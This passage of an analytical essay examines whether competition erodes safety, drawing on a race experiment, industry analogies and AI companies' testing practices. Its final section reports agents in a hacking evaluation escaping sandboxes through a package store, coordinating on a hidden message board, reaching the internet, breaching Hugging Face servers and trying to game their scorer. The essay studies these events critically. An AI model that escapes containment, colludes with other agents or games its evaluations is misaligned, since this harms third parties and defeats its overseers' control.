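| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 3, 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 4, 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 6.5, 6 |

Ana wins with 108.4 points, but her risk of a setback is 3/5 × 60, or 36 percent, so her expected score is 69.4. Ben keeps his 6.6 points and runs no risk. If Ana had chosen Safe in round 4, they would have tied with 57 points each and a 24 percent risk, and her expected score would have been lower, at 43.3.

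Over a race of average length (nine rounds), players who never change their choice can expect these earnings:

| | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At the two higher caps, both players do far better if neither takes risks. But mutual safety is hard to sustain, because a player whose rival always plays Safe can win the race by half a step with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a cap of 60 percent, that move earns the player about 103 points instead of 59.

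### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before they collected any data, so they couldn't fit them to the results afterwards. They expected people to play more safely with a 90 percent cap than with a 60 percent cap. They also measured each player's general attitude to risk by offering a choice of six gambles, and expected it to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

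Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe an average of 55.8 percent of the time with the 60 percent cap and 56.4 percent with the 90 percent cap, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' choice of gamble did not predict anything that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

The researchers added the group with a 10 percent cap later, after seeing that many people opened with Unsafe and then reacted to their rival. This group chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the others. One figure caption in the paper has the direction reversed. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the groups also differed in when they were run and who was in them. The researchers ran them at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10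 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer distinguishable from zero.

A ninefold increase in the danger to themselves made people at most slightly more careful. This fits poorly with the idea, which Fudenberg and Koh derive formally, that enough danger to a racer's own earnings will slow the racer down. When Fernández Domingos and Han reduce their game to four simple strategies, the only equilibrium at the 90 percent cap is to start Safe and then copy the rival, so two players following it would never choose Unsafe.

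### Reacting to a rival

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice. This analysis was exploratory, so its results need confirmation from new data more than a registered result would.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In the most detailed version of the regression, among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 2.7; coefficient 0.607, standard error 0.192). For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 65 percent of the time. The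 estimate is higher for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

The registered plan also included a regression that lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (standard error 0.148), which is just short of significant by the usual threshold. Some of the association may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players responding to each other's moves.

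### Falling behind

The paper's title is based on a weaker result. When both players have just chosen Safe, each step a player is behind multiplies their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, with a confidence interval from just above 1.0 to 1.8. The corresponding regression coefficient, for each step of lead, is −0.296, with a standard error of 0.149 (p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's choice in round 1, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113).

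The effect of position also depends on the player's own last move. If that move was Unsafe, the regression adds 0.466 (standard error 0.182) to the coefficient, which changes its sign. Adding up the published coefficients gives four cases:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Coefficient per step ahead | Odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | × 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | × 0.92 |
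| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | × 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | × 1.23 |

Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, while those who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to repeat it if they were ahead. In a regression that assumes position has the same effect on everyone, the coefficient is +0.065 with a standard error of 0.067, so there is no sign in the data as a whole that trailing players took more risk.

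One likely reason is that choosing Unsafe builds a lead, so people inclined to choose it get ahead and keep choosing it. Comparing leaders with followers is therefore partly a comparison of two kinds of people. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that earlier choices affect both the state of the race and the next choice, and that their coefficients are associations, not causal effects.

The trailing players who did switch to Unsafe may have had a reason other than fear. Under the rules, only winners can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up can collect Unsafe's higher payoff without risk.

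### Nobody raced alone

Every participant in this experiment had one rival and competed for the same prize, and only the cap on the risk varied. The results therefore show how people behave inside a race, but not whether the race made anyone less safe. A person playing alone would also have noticed that Unsafe pays more per round, and might have chosen it just as often. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the study's limitations, but still conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure.

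The missing comparison matters because people also gamble without an opponent. In the experiment in *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024), each participant watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, with a downward move more likely. Participants chose when to stop, and whoever stopped at the higher number won a prize. The same people also did the task alone, where the best choice was to stop at once. Their risk-taking followed much the same pattern either way. When the number tended to fall fastest, they were even less likely to stop immediately alone than in a contest.

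Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, gave 280 students 100 units of money in each of nine rounds to keep or put into a lottery. Some students kept whatever they earned, while others competed in groups of three for a single prize. Among students who chose and saw results every round, competition raised the average stake from 49 to 60. Among those who did so only every third round, the average was 59 without competition and 55 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The published version, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), reports only "a tendency" towards more risk with more frequent feedback in tournaments. On this evidence, competition can increase risk-taking but doesn't always do so.

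Other experiments put everyone in a contest and varied the level of competition. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran a tournament in which the best bet was always zero. Each bet had a one in five chance of paying off, so a player who bet less than each of three rivals would win the prize whenever all three lost their bets, which would happen 51 percent of the time. Players could bet up to 100 units, and on average they bet 17.8 against one rival, 36.7 against three, and about 51 against three when they also learned the winner's score after each round. Even a taste for risk cannot justify these bets, because they only lowered a player's chance of winning the prize. The game against three rivals may have been harder to think through, but the result still makes it plausible that people treat a contest as a reason to gamble.

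The number of rivals and the way prizes are awarded affected risk-taking in other experiments too. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests between two players with contests among eight, and contests decided by small differences in performance with contests where those differences mattered less. People were especially prone to take risks when there were many players and small differences counted, the same conditions under which danger is greatest in the 2013 race model. *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2019) found that participants spent substantial sums on making their results more variable when the winner took everything. A scheme with three levels of prize limited this, though imperfectly.

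### Followers who gamble and followers who give up

The idea that trailing makes people reckless has more support from earlier contests than from the AI race. In Eriksen and Kvaløy's tournament with feedback every round, trailing students staked 68 units on average and leaders staked 47. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two players who each chose a risky or a safe strategy, sometimes after one had received a head start. Embrey and colleagues summarise the result by saying that laggards tended to take higher risks. But Nieken and Sliwka also found that behaviour depended on the size of the lead and on whether the outcomes of the two players' risky strategies were correlated. If the strategies tend to succeed or fail together, a leader can protect the lead by taking the same gamble as the follower.

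In patent-race experiments, players pay for research and the first to reach a target wins. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and that the gap between players mostly did not affect investment in the way theory predicted. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a more recent experiment, varied the players' starting positions and found that effort was highest among players who were tied, lower among leaders and lowest among followers.

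The difference probably depends on whether the follower bears the losses from trying to catch up. A follower in a patent race spends money on a contest it will probably lose, so it has a reason to ease off. In a tournament with one prize, a follower who gambles and fails loses nothing, because second place earns the same as last. A lagging AI company could be in either position. Training a larger model costs money whether or not the company catches up, but skipping a month of testing saves money and time, and any resulting harm may never affect the company.

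The AI race experiment leaves out the hazard externality, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Players might take more risks if others bore the loss, or they might hesitate to hurt a stranger for £2.

### A more decisive experiment

To find out whether competition lowers safety, researchers would recruit everyone from one pool at the same time and assign them at random to race or to play alone. Removing the rival would also remove the prize for winning, so researchers could give each solo player a hidden target, taken from a player's final score in an earlier race, and award the same 100 points for beating it. Solo players would then have the same reason to hurry but no rival to watch or respond to. A third group could earn a fixed amount per step with no prize. Comparing this group with the solo players would isolate the effect of the prize, and comparing the solo players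 with the racers would isolate the effect of the rival.

The experiment would also need to assign positions randomly. If it randomly chose some players to start half a step or a full step ahead, their lead would not reflect their willingness to take risks. Losers as well as winners would have to face possible setbacks, so that players who fell behind still risked something by choosing Unsafe.

Such a study would need more people than this one had. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 10 percent group and the others, it would need about 175 independent participants in each group, and more if paired players influence each other.

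They could then split every group again, so that the setback falls either on the player who chose Unsafe or on a bystander who made no choice and loses a payment. If racers took more risks than solo players only when the bystander bore the loss, an experiment in which players bear all the risk themselves would not have shown the effect.

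## What competition did to safety and quality in other industries

Economists can't randomly assign real companies to race or work alone, so they have compared people who did the same job under different amounts of competition. Two of the most careful studies, one of biologists and one of car mechanics, found that quality was lower where competition was stronger.

### Scientists racing to publish

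*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so if a scientist keeps improving the work, another team may publish first. Hill and Stein expected scientists to rush most on the most important proteins, because these attract the most teams.

Scientists deposit protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each one on measures such as the sharpness of the experimental data and how well the proposed shape fits the data. These scores do not depend on anyone's opinion of the research. Hill and Stein took 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein, and predicted how often other scientists would cite each one. They used only facts available before the work began, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about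 the protein. They compared promising structures (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th).

At university and company labs, promising protein structures were about 60 percent more likely than others to have teams racing to solve them. Labs deposited the promising structures about two and a half months sooner after collecting the data, and these structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A preference for famous proteins among careless scientists could explain only part of this gap, because when Hill and Stein compared each scientist's promising projects with the same scientist's other projects, the promising ones were still about 0.5 standard deviations lower in quality.

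The main alternative explanation is that promising proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size shrinks the quality gap by only a tenth, but other factors also affect difficulty. Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent at other labs, so they had less to gain from being first. If difficulty alone explained the gap, quality should have dropped as much for promising proteins at the consortia as at other labs. It dropped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the consortia and 0.65 at the other labs. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition.

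The 0.4 figure depends on the consortia being a fair comparison. They averaged 8.1 authors per structure, compared with 4.6 at other labs. If larger teams handle difficult proteins better, some of the 0.4 comes from how the consortia organised their work. The figure could also be too low, because the consortia may have cared a little about being first.

Structures that turned out to be in a race were also no worse than the rest, which is awkward for the argument. The difference was 0.018 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, only some of whom later show up in the archive. They therefore used human proteins as a stand-in for feared competition, because medical uses make these proteins more attractive to study. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein attribute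 a quality loss of 0.2 standard deviations to that difference. That is a large effect for such a small change in risk, and the estimate is valid only if human proteins differ in no other way that affects quality.

A survey by Hill and Stein avoids the problem of difficult proteins. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of the checks they would carry out first. Most of the other fields surveyed showed the same pattern. The answers are about imaginary projects and come from the minority of scientists who replied, but they support the claim that rivals cause haste. The evidence that rivals make people skip checks is weaker, because the drop was so small.

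Haste does not always lower quality, either. On average, the consortia deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other labs, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and the structures were no worse in quality. At other labs, quality seems to have suffered because scientists spent less time on the work itself.

In structural biology, later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by redoing poor structures, at a typical cost of $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

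### Inspectors who compete for customers

Car inspections are closer to AI safety testing, because the inspector's job is to protect people other than the driver. In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions test and the state sets the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. A garage that loses a customer also loses repair work, which is worth far more than the inspection fee.

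Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, and adjusted for each car's age, make, model, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional station nearby raised the chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Since 7 percent of cars failed, this means about one in eighty cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. Over the four years, there were at least 39,000 more passes than there would have been if no station had had another nearby. The first nearby rival seems to have about three times the average effect.

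Garages choose where to open, which is the main reason to doubt that competition itself made them more lenient. Drivers in areas with many garages might look after their cars better, or mechanics might learn tricks from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively call the relationship causal. They used a comparison group of 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. Those stations did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. But the published coefficients imply that their pass rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points per neighbour, which competition can't explain. Fleets in areas with many garages must differ in other ways, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

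The inspection rules allow a better test because they make cheating easier with older cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks, which the computer completes only after more driving. Inspectors are allowed to pass a car built in 2000 or earlier with two incomplete checks, but a newer car with only one. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of newer cars. Careful owners or better repairs would probably have raised the pass rate of newer cars too, so cheating is the most likely explanation.

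A stricter test largely removed the effect of competition, which suggests a remedy. State officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but audits alone did not end the leniency.

New stations, which needed customers most, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did. Luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around, got no extra leniency.

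This market worked normally in the sense that garages gave customers the pass they wanted, but other people had to breathe the dirty air. More competition made this hazard externality worse. Crowded markets don't always produce misconduct, though. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), many small firms can compete without misconduct if they respond to newcomers by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction, although passing a dirty car probably provokes very little.

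### Airlines under price competition

The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no increase in accident risk after deregulation. Accident rates fell substantially over the whole period. Many people had expected safety to suffer, and the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had harmed it (quoted in McKenzie, *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*), but the accident record gives this view little support. Rose's before-and-after comparison has no control group, however. Aircraft and air traffic control were improving in the same years, so competition could have slowed the fall in accident rates without anyone noticing.

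Rose's main result is that airlines with higher operating margins tended to have fewer accidents the following year. After allowing for flight length, the airline's experience and the risks of flying abroad or in Alaska, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it unlikely that the result simply reflects well-run airlines being good at both profits and safety.

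The link between low profits and accidents was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. If competition cuts profits, it could therefore make small airlines less safe. But Rose measured profits, not competition, and she says her results are not an argument for or against deregulation.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. So the riskier airlines were those close to their target, where a small saving could decide whether they reached it. This resembles the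 2013 race model, in which cutting safety is most tempting when a small gain can change who wins.

Price competition did little visible harm to airline safety, partly because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went on regulating safety after the government freed fares, so airlines competed above a common minimum. Insurers and employees also had reasons to watch the airlines, and crashes are hard to hide. Passengers did less to keep airlines safe. The economist Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality they offer, and that market failures leave the mainstream carriers much alike in safety. Competition mostly left safety to the regulator and did not give passengers a choice of safer airlines.

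### Cars and the safety that buyers can see

Car buyers can't tell by looking at a car how it will perform in a crash. In the late 1970s, the US government began publishing crash-test results, and in the 1990s it turned them into star ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, began rating cars too. Manufacturers now advertise good ratings and redesign cars that do badly.

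Manufacturers also concentrate on what the testers measure. In 2012, the institute introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Many cars that had done well in older tests did badly in this one, and manufacturers strengthened them over the next few years. In 2016, the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side, and manufacturers started to strengthen it too.

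Ratings, changes in regulations and changes in technology all influenced car safety in this period, but only the ratings readily explain why manufacturers protected the driver and neglected the passenger. Competition can improve safety where customers can see the result.

In the other industries too, competition rewards safety or quality only if customers can observe it and are willing to pay for it. The quality of a protein structure is public, but scientists give the most credit to whoever comes first. Drivers can easily tell whether a garage is lenient, but they want leniency. A car buyer who pays for a better safety rating mainly protects the people inside the car and has much less reason to pay for the safety of pedestrians. A heavier car can protect its occupants while increasing the danger to whoever it hits.

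### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators can trace how a single disaster happened, though one case can't show how often competition weakens safety. Those who investigated the Boeing 737 MAX had unusually good access. The plane entered service in 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, respectively, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

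Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled, and had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not check it against the other. In both crashes, the sensor in use gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Other safety measures were also weak or missing, since pilots' training had not covered MCAS and the FAA had not fully examined it.

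According to JURIST, congressional investigators blamed the 737 MAX crashes on production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among those who certified the plane, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The production pressure came from competition with Airbus's new A320neo. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* quotes Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, as saying that Boeing managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Some Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA also failed to tell the agency about possible safety problems.

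Boeing's customers made matters worse by wanting less pilot training. Airlines save money if pilots can switch to a new model without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required that training. Airlines are professional buyers who understand aircraft, but in this case they favored a weaker safety measure, much as New York's drivers did.

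Competition explains Boeing's schedule, its decision to update an old design and its reluctance to train pilots, but it explains the rest less well. Engineers at a monopoly could also have misjudged how quickly pilots would react, which Business Jet Traveler lists among the findings of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's majority staff wrote that report alone, so it may be partisan. Airbus faced the same rivalry without a comparable disaster, although it was ahead. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls the certification arrangement Boeing used nearly universal in manufacturing. Most plausibly, competition created the pressure and a compliant regulator failed to resist it.

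### Uber's test car

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid stopping for false alarms.

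The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was looking at her phone. Months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so there was no colleague in the car to notice.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture, as well as Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. The board did not list competition, which may still have contributed. Uber was well behind Waymo, Google's sister company, and the *New York Times* reported at the time that Uber's team was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. But Waymo was competing too and had no such crash. Uber's lack of basic safety management practices explains the crash better than competition does, though a company in less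 of a hurry might have adopted those practices sooner.

When Uber returned to public roads that December, it had put a second operator back in each car and kept Volvo's automatic braking on, so both measures were apparently practical. Driverless taxis have since built up a far longer safety record, so the crash is better evidence of how Uber ran its tests than of how safe self-driving cars are in general.

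### Nuclear weapons on alert

The Cold War was a race between states, with no customers. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examines how the US military handled its nuclear weapons. It is a scholarly study based on declassified files and interviews, and it covers many accidents that the public had barely heard of.

Some nuclear weapons safety failures came directly from the rush to be ready. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana hurried the first Minuteman missiles into service, using improvised procedures that bypassed safeguards against an unauthorised launch. In the same week, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and sounded the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the order to launch nuclear-armed fighters instead. An officer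 drove onto the runway and stopped them.

Bombers also flew with nuclear weapons on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1968, one carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the US base at Thule in Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. To help prevent a mistaken war, the bomber had been watching over Thule's early-warning radar so that commanders would know if the Soviet Union attacked it. Sagan points out that a crash onto the radar station could have looked like such an attack, which might have led to war.

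Sagan used these incidents to compare two theories. One is that well-run organisations can handle dangerous technology safely through backups, training and learning from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to intervene. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion favours the first theory, but Sagan concluded that the long list of near-disasters fits the second better. He also found that military organisations protected their reputations by hiding failures or blaming them on individuals, which made the failures harder to learn from.

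Rivalry with the Soviet Union put the bombers in the air and rushed the missile crews, but it does not explain the bad wiring or the concealment, which also occur in organisations without an enemy. Both sides had a strong interest in avoiding accidents. The United States ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons after Thule, while the Cold War continued, so the rivalry had never made those flights strictly necessary.

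### How closely these cases resemble AI

| Case | Who can judge the safety or quality | Who bears the harm | Outside control | Chance to learn from small failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Other scientists, from public scores | Later researchers | Little | Good, since teams can redo the work |
| Emissions tests | Regulators, with difficulty | People who breathe the air | Regular audits | Poor, since a false pass goes unnoticed |
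| Airliners | Airlines in part, passengers hardly | Passengers and crews | Strong, but partly delegated | Good |
| Cars | Buyers, from crash ratings | Occupants and other road users | Strong | Good |
| Uber's test car | Almost nobody outside Uber | Other road users | Weak | Limited by a small fleet |
| Cold War nuclear weapons | Insiders only | Potentially everyone | Almost none outside the government | Poor because of secrecy |
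| General-purpose AI models | Users for everyday faults, specialists for rare dangers | Users and outsiders | Weaker than in aviation | Good for common faults, poor for rare disasters |

Structural biology's incentives most closely match those in AI development. Hill and Stein would expect the same result in other fields where people agree on which projects are valuable, coming second is a serious disadvantage, and quality improves steadily with time. Frontier developers largely agree on what to build, and many of them believe that coming second is a serious disadvantage. Quality improves steadily with time in testing, which takes weeks, but less clearly in research on general safety measures, where one good idea may matter more than another month of work. The harm is very different, though, because a later team can replace a poor protein structure, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous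 model once the public has downloaded its files.

New York's garages are a warning about outside testers rather than developers. If AI companies choose who evaluates their models, and an evaluator who reports bad results loses the next contract, the evaluator has the same incentive as the garages. The emissions data suggest that making tests hard to manipulate would help. Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator would address the incentive itself.

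Aviation had a much stronger regulator than AI has, yet the FAA still approved the flawed 737 MAX. Boeing could not sell the plane without that approval, while a US developer needs no comparable certificate to release a general-purpose model. Airlines also have more opportunity to learn from close calls. For every million departures in the early 1980s, large carriers in Rose's data reported about 87 hazardous incidents and had about three accidents. They could study the many incidents and apply the lessons to planes that stayed in service for decades. AI developers also see many small failures, but they replace their models within months, and a fault in one model may not predict the faults of the next.

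Crash ratings are the most hopeful precedent, but they would be hard to copy for AI, for two reasons. A car crash is a limited kind of event that engineers can stage in a laboratory, but people use general-purpose models for tasks that no tester has listed. Also, people who buy a safer car protect themselves, while a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon mostly protects people other than its buyer. Ratings could make AI companies compete on privacy or reliability, but they would work for dangers to outsiders only if insurers, courts or governments penalized companies for bad scores.

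Uber's crash most closely resembles AI deployment because the victim was not a customer, the state imposed little oversight, and the company relied on human attention, which tires, to make up for the safeguards it had removed. The Cold War is the better comparison for military AI, where secrecy keeps outsiders from judging safety and a commander who fears falling behind has no customers to lose. In both cases, the organisation restored or adopted a precaution after an accident showed its value, and it did so without ceasing to compete. AI developers will get such a warning only if their first serious accident is small in scale.

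## How AI companies have tested, released and held back models

AI companies publish a good deal about their safety work, and they write most of it themselves. Together with leaks and a few outside investigations, these records show how long some companies tested their models, what the tests missed, how binding the companies' rules were, and when they held models back.

### Testing time

The best-known evidence that frontier developers hurry is a Financial Times story from April 2025. It reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The story's sources were eight people familiar with the testing, according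 to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and it also reported that the tests had fewer resources and were less thorough.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automation. When a reporter asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

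Both accounts may be accurate. A program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. But automation speeds up only the tests people have already written, and a short deadline mostly hurts the slower work of experts who look for dangers nobody has thought of.

The two figures also measure different things. Six months was the testing time for one new model, and less than a week was the shortest time some testers got with a later one. Treating them as the ends of a trend gives a fall of about 96 percent, but we can learn little from that about the typical model. Wikis repeat other percentages without naming a source, and these deserve no weight. Measuring the trend would require three dates for every model: when developers finished the version they meant to release, when testers received it, and when customers did. It would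 also require separating new models from minor updates, which need less testing.

The story is good evidence that OpenAI gave some testers much less time than before, and that at least one person close to the work thought this was reckless. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI cut the time. City AM and Semafor both reported the cut alongside OpenAI's race with its rivals, but a company can also shorten its tests because it has learned how to run them.

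### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill by having an agent exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. It left out the safeguards in its public products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The sandboxes could still fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. Agents left each other notes in this store and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

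Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents seldom gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check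 how they had obtained them. They searched Hugging Face largely for clues about that program. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The damage was real all the same. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The same report shows how many chances OpenAI's staff had to intervene:

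| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator access to Artifactory, and take it offline |
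| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after blocking the known flaws |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its link to the attack |

The responders on 27 June had recognised the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

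### Whether haste was a cause

OpenAI blamed the way its models had learned to cheat in training, the missing safeguards in its test environment, and staff who did not pass on early warnings. It did not mention deadlines or competitors. Wijk and colleagues did not mention haste either, but this is very weak evidence that haste played no part. They were studying the agents, not the managers. OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that they also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

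Some of the facts are consistent with OpenAI having rushed. It restarted the tests two days after it found that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. It also did not run software it already had that might have caught them. This software read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, called a chain of thought, and flagged bad behaviour.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on large training runs and on models its own staff were using, because it considered those the riskiest. The company now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the models being monitored, which a developer could otherwise use for research. Safety and speed were therefore competing for the same computing power, as in the simplest models of a race between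 developers. But even a developer without rivals would have to choose what to monitor if its computing power were limited.

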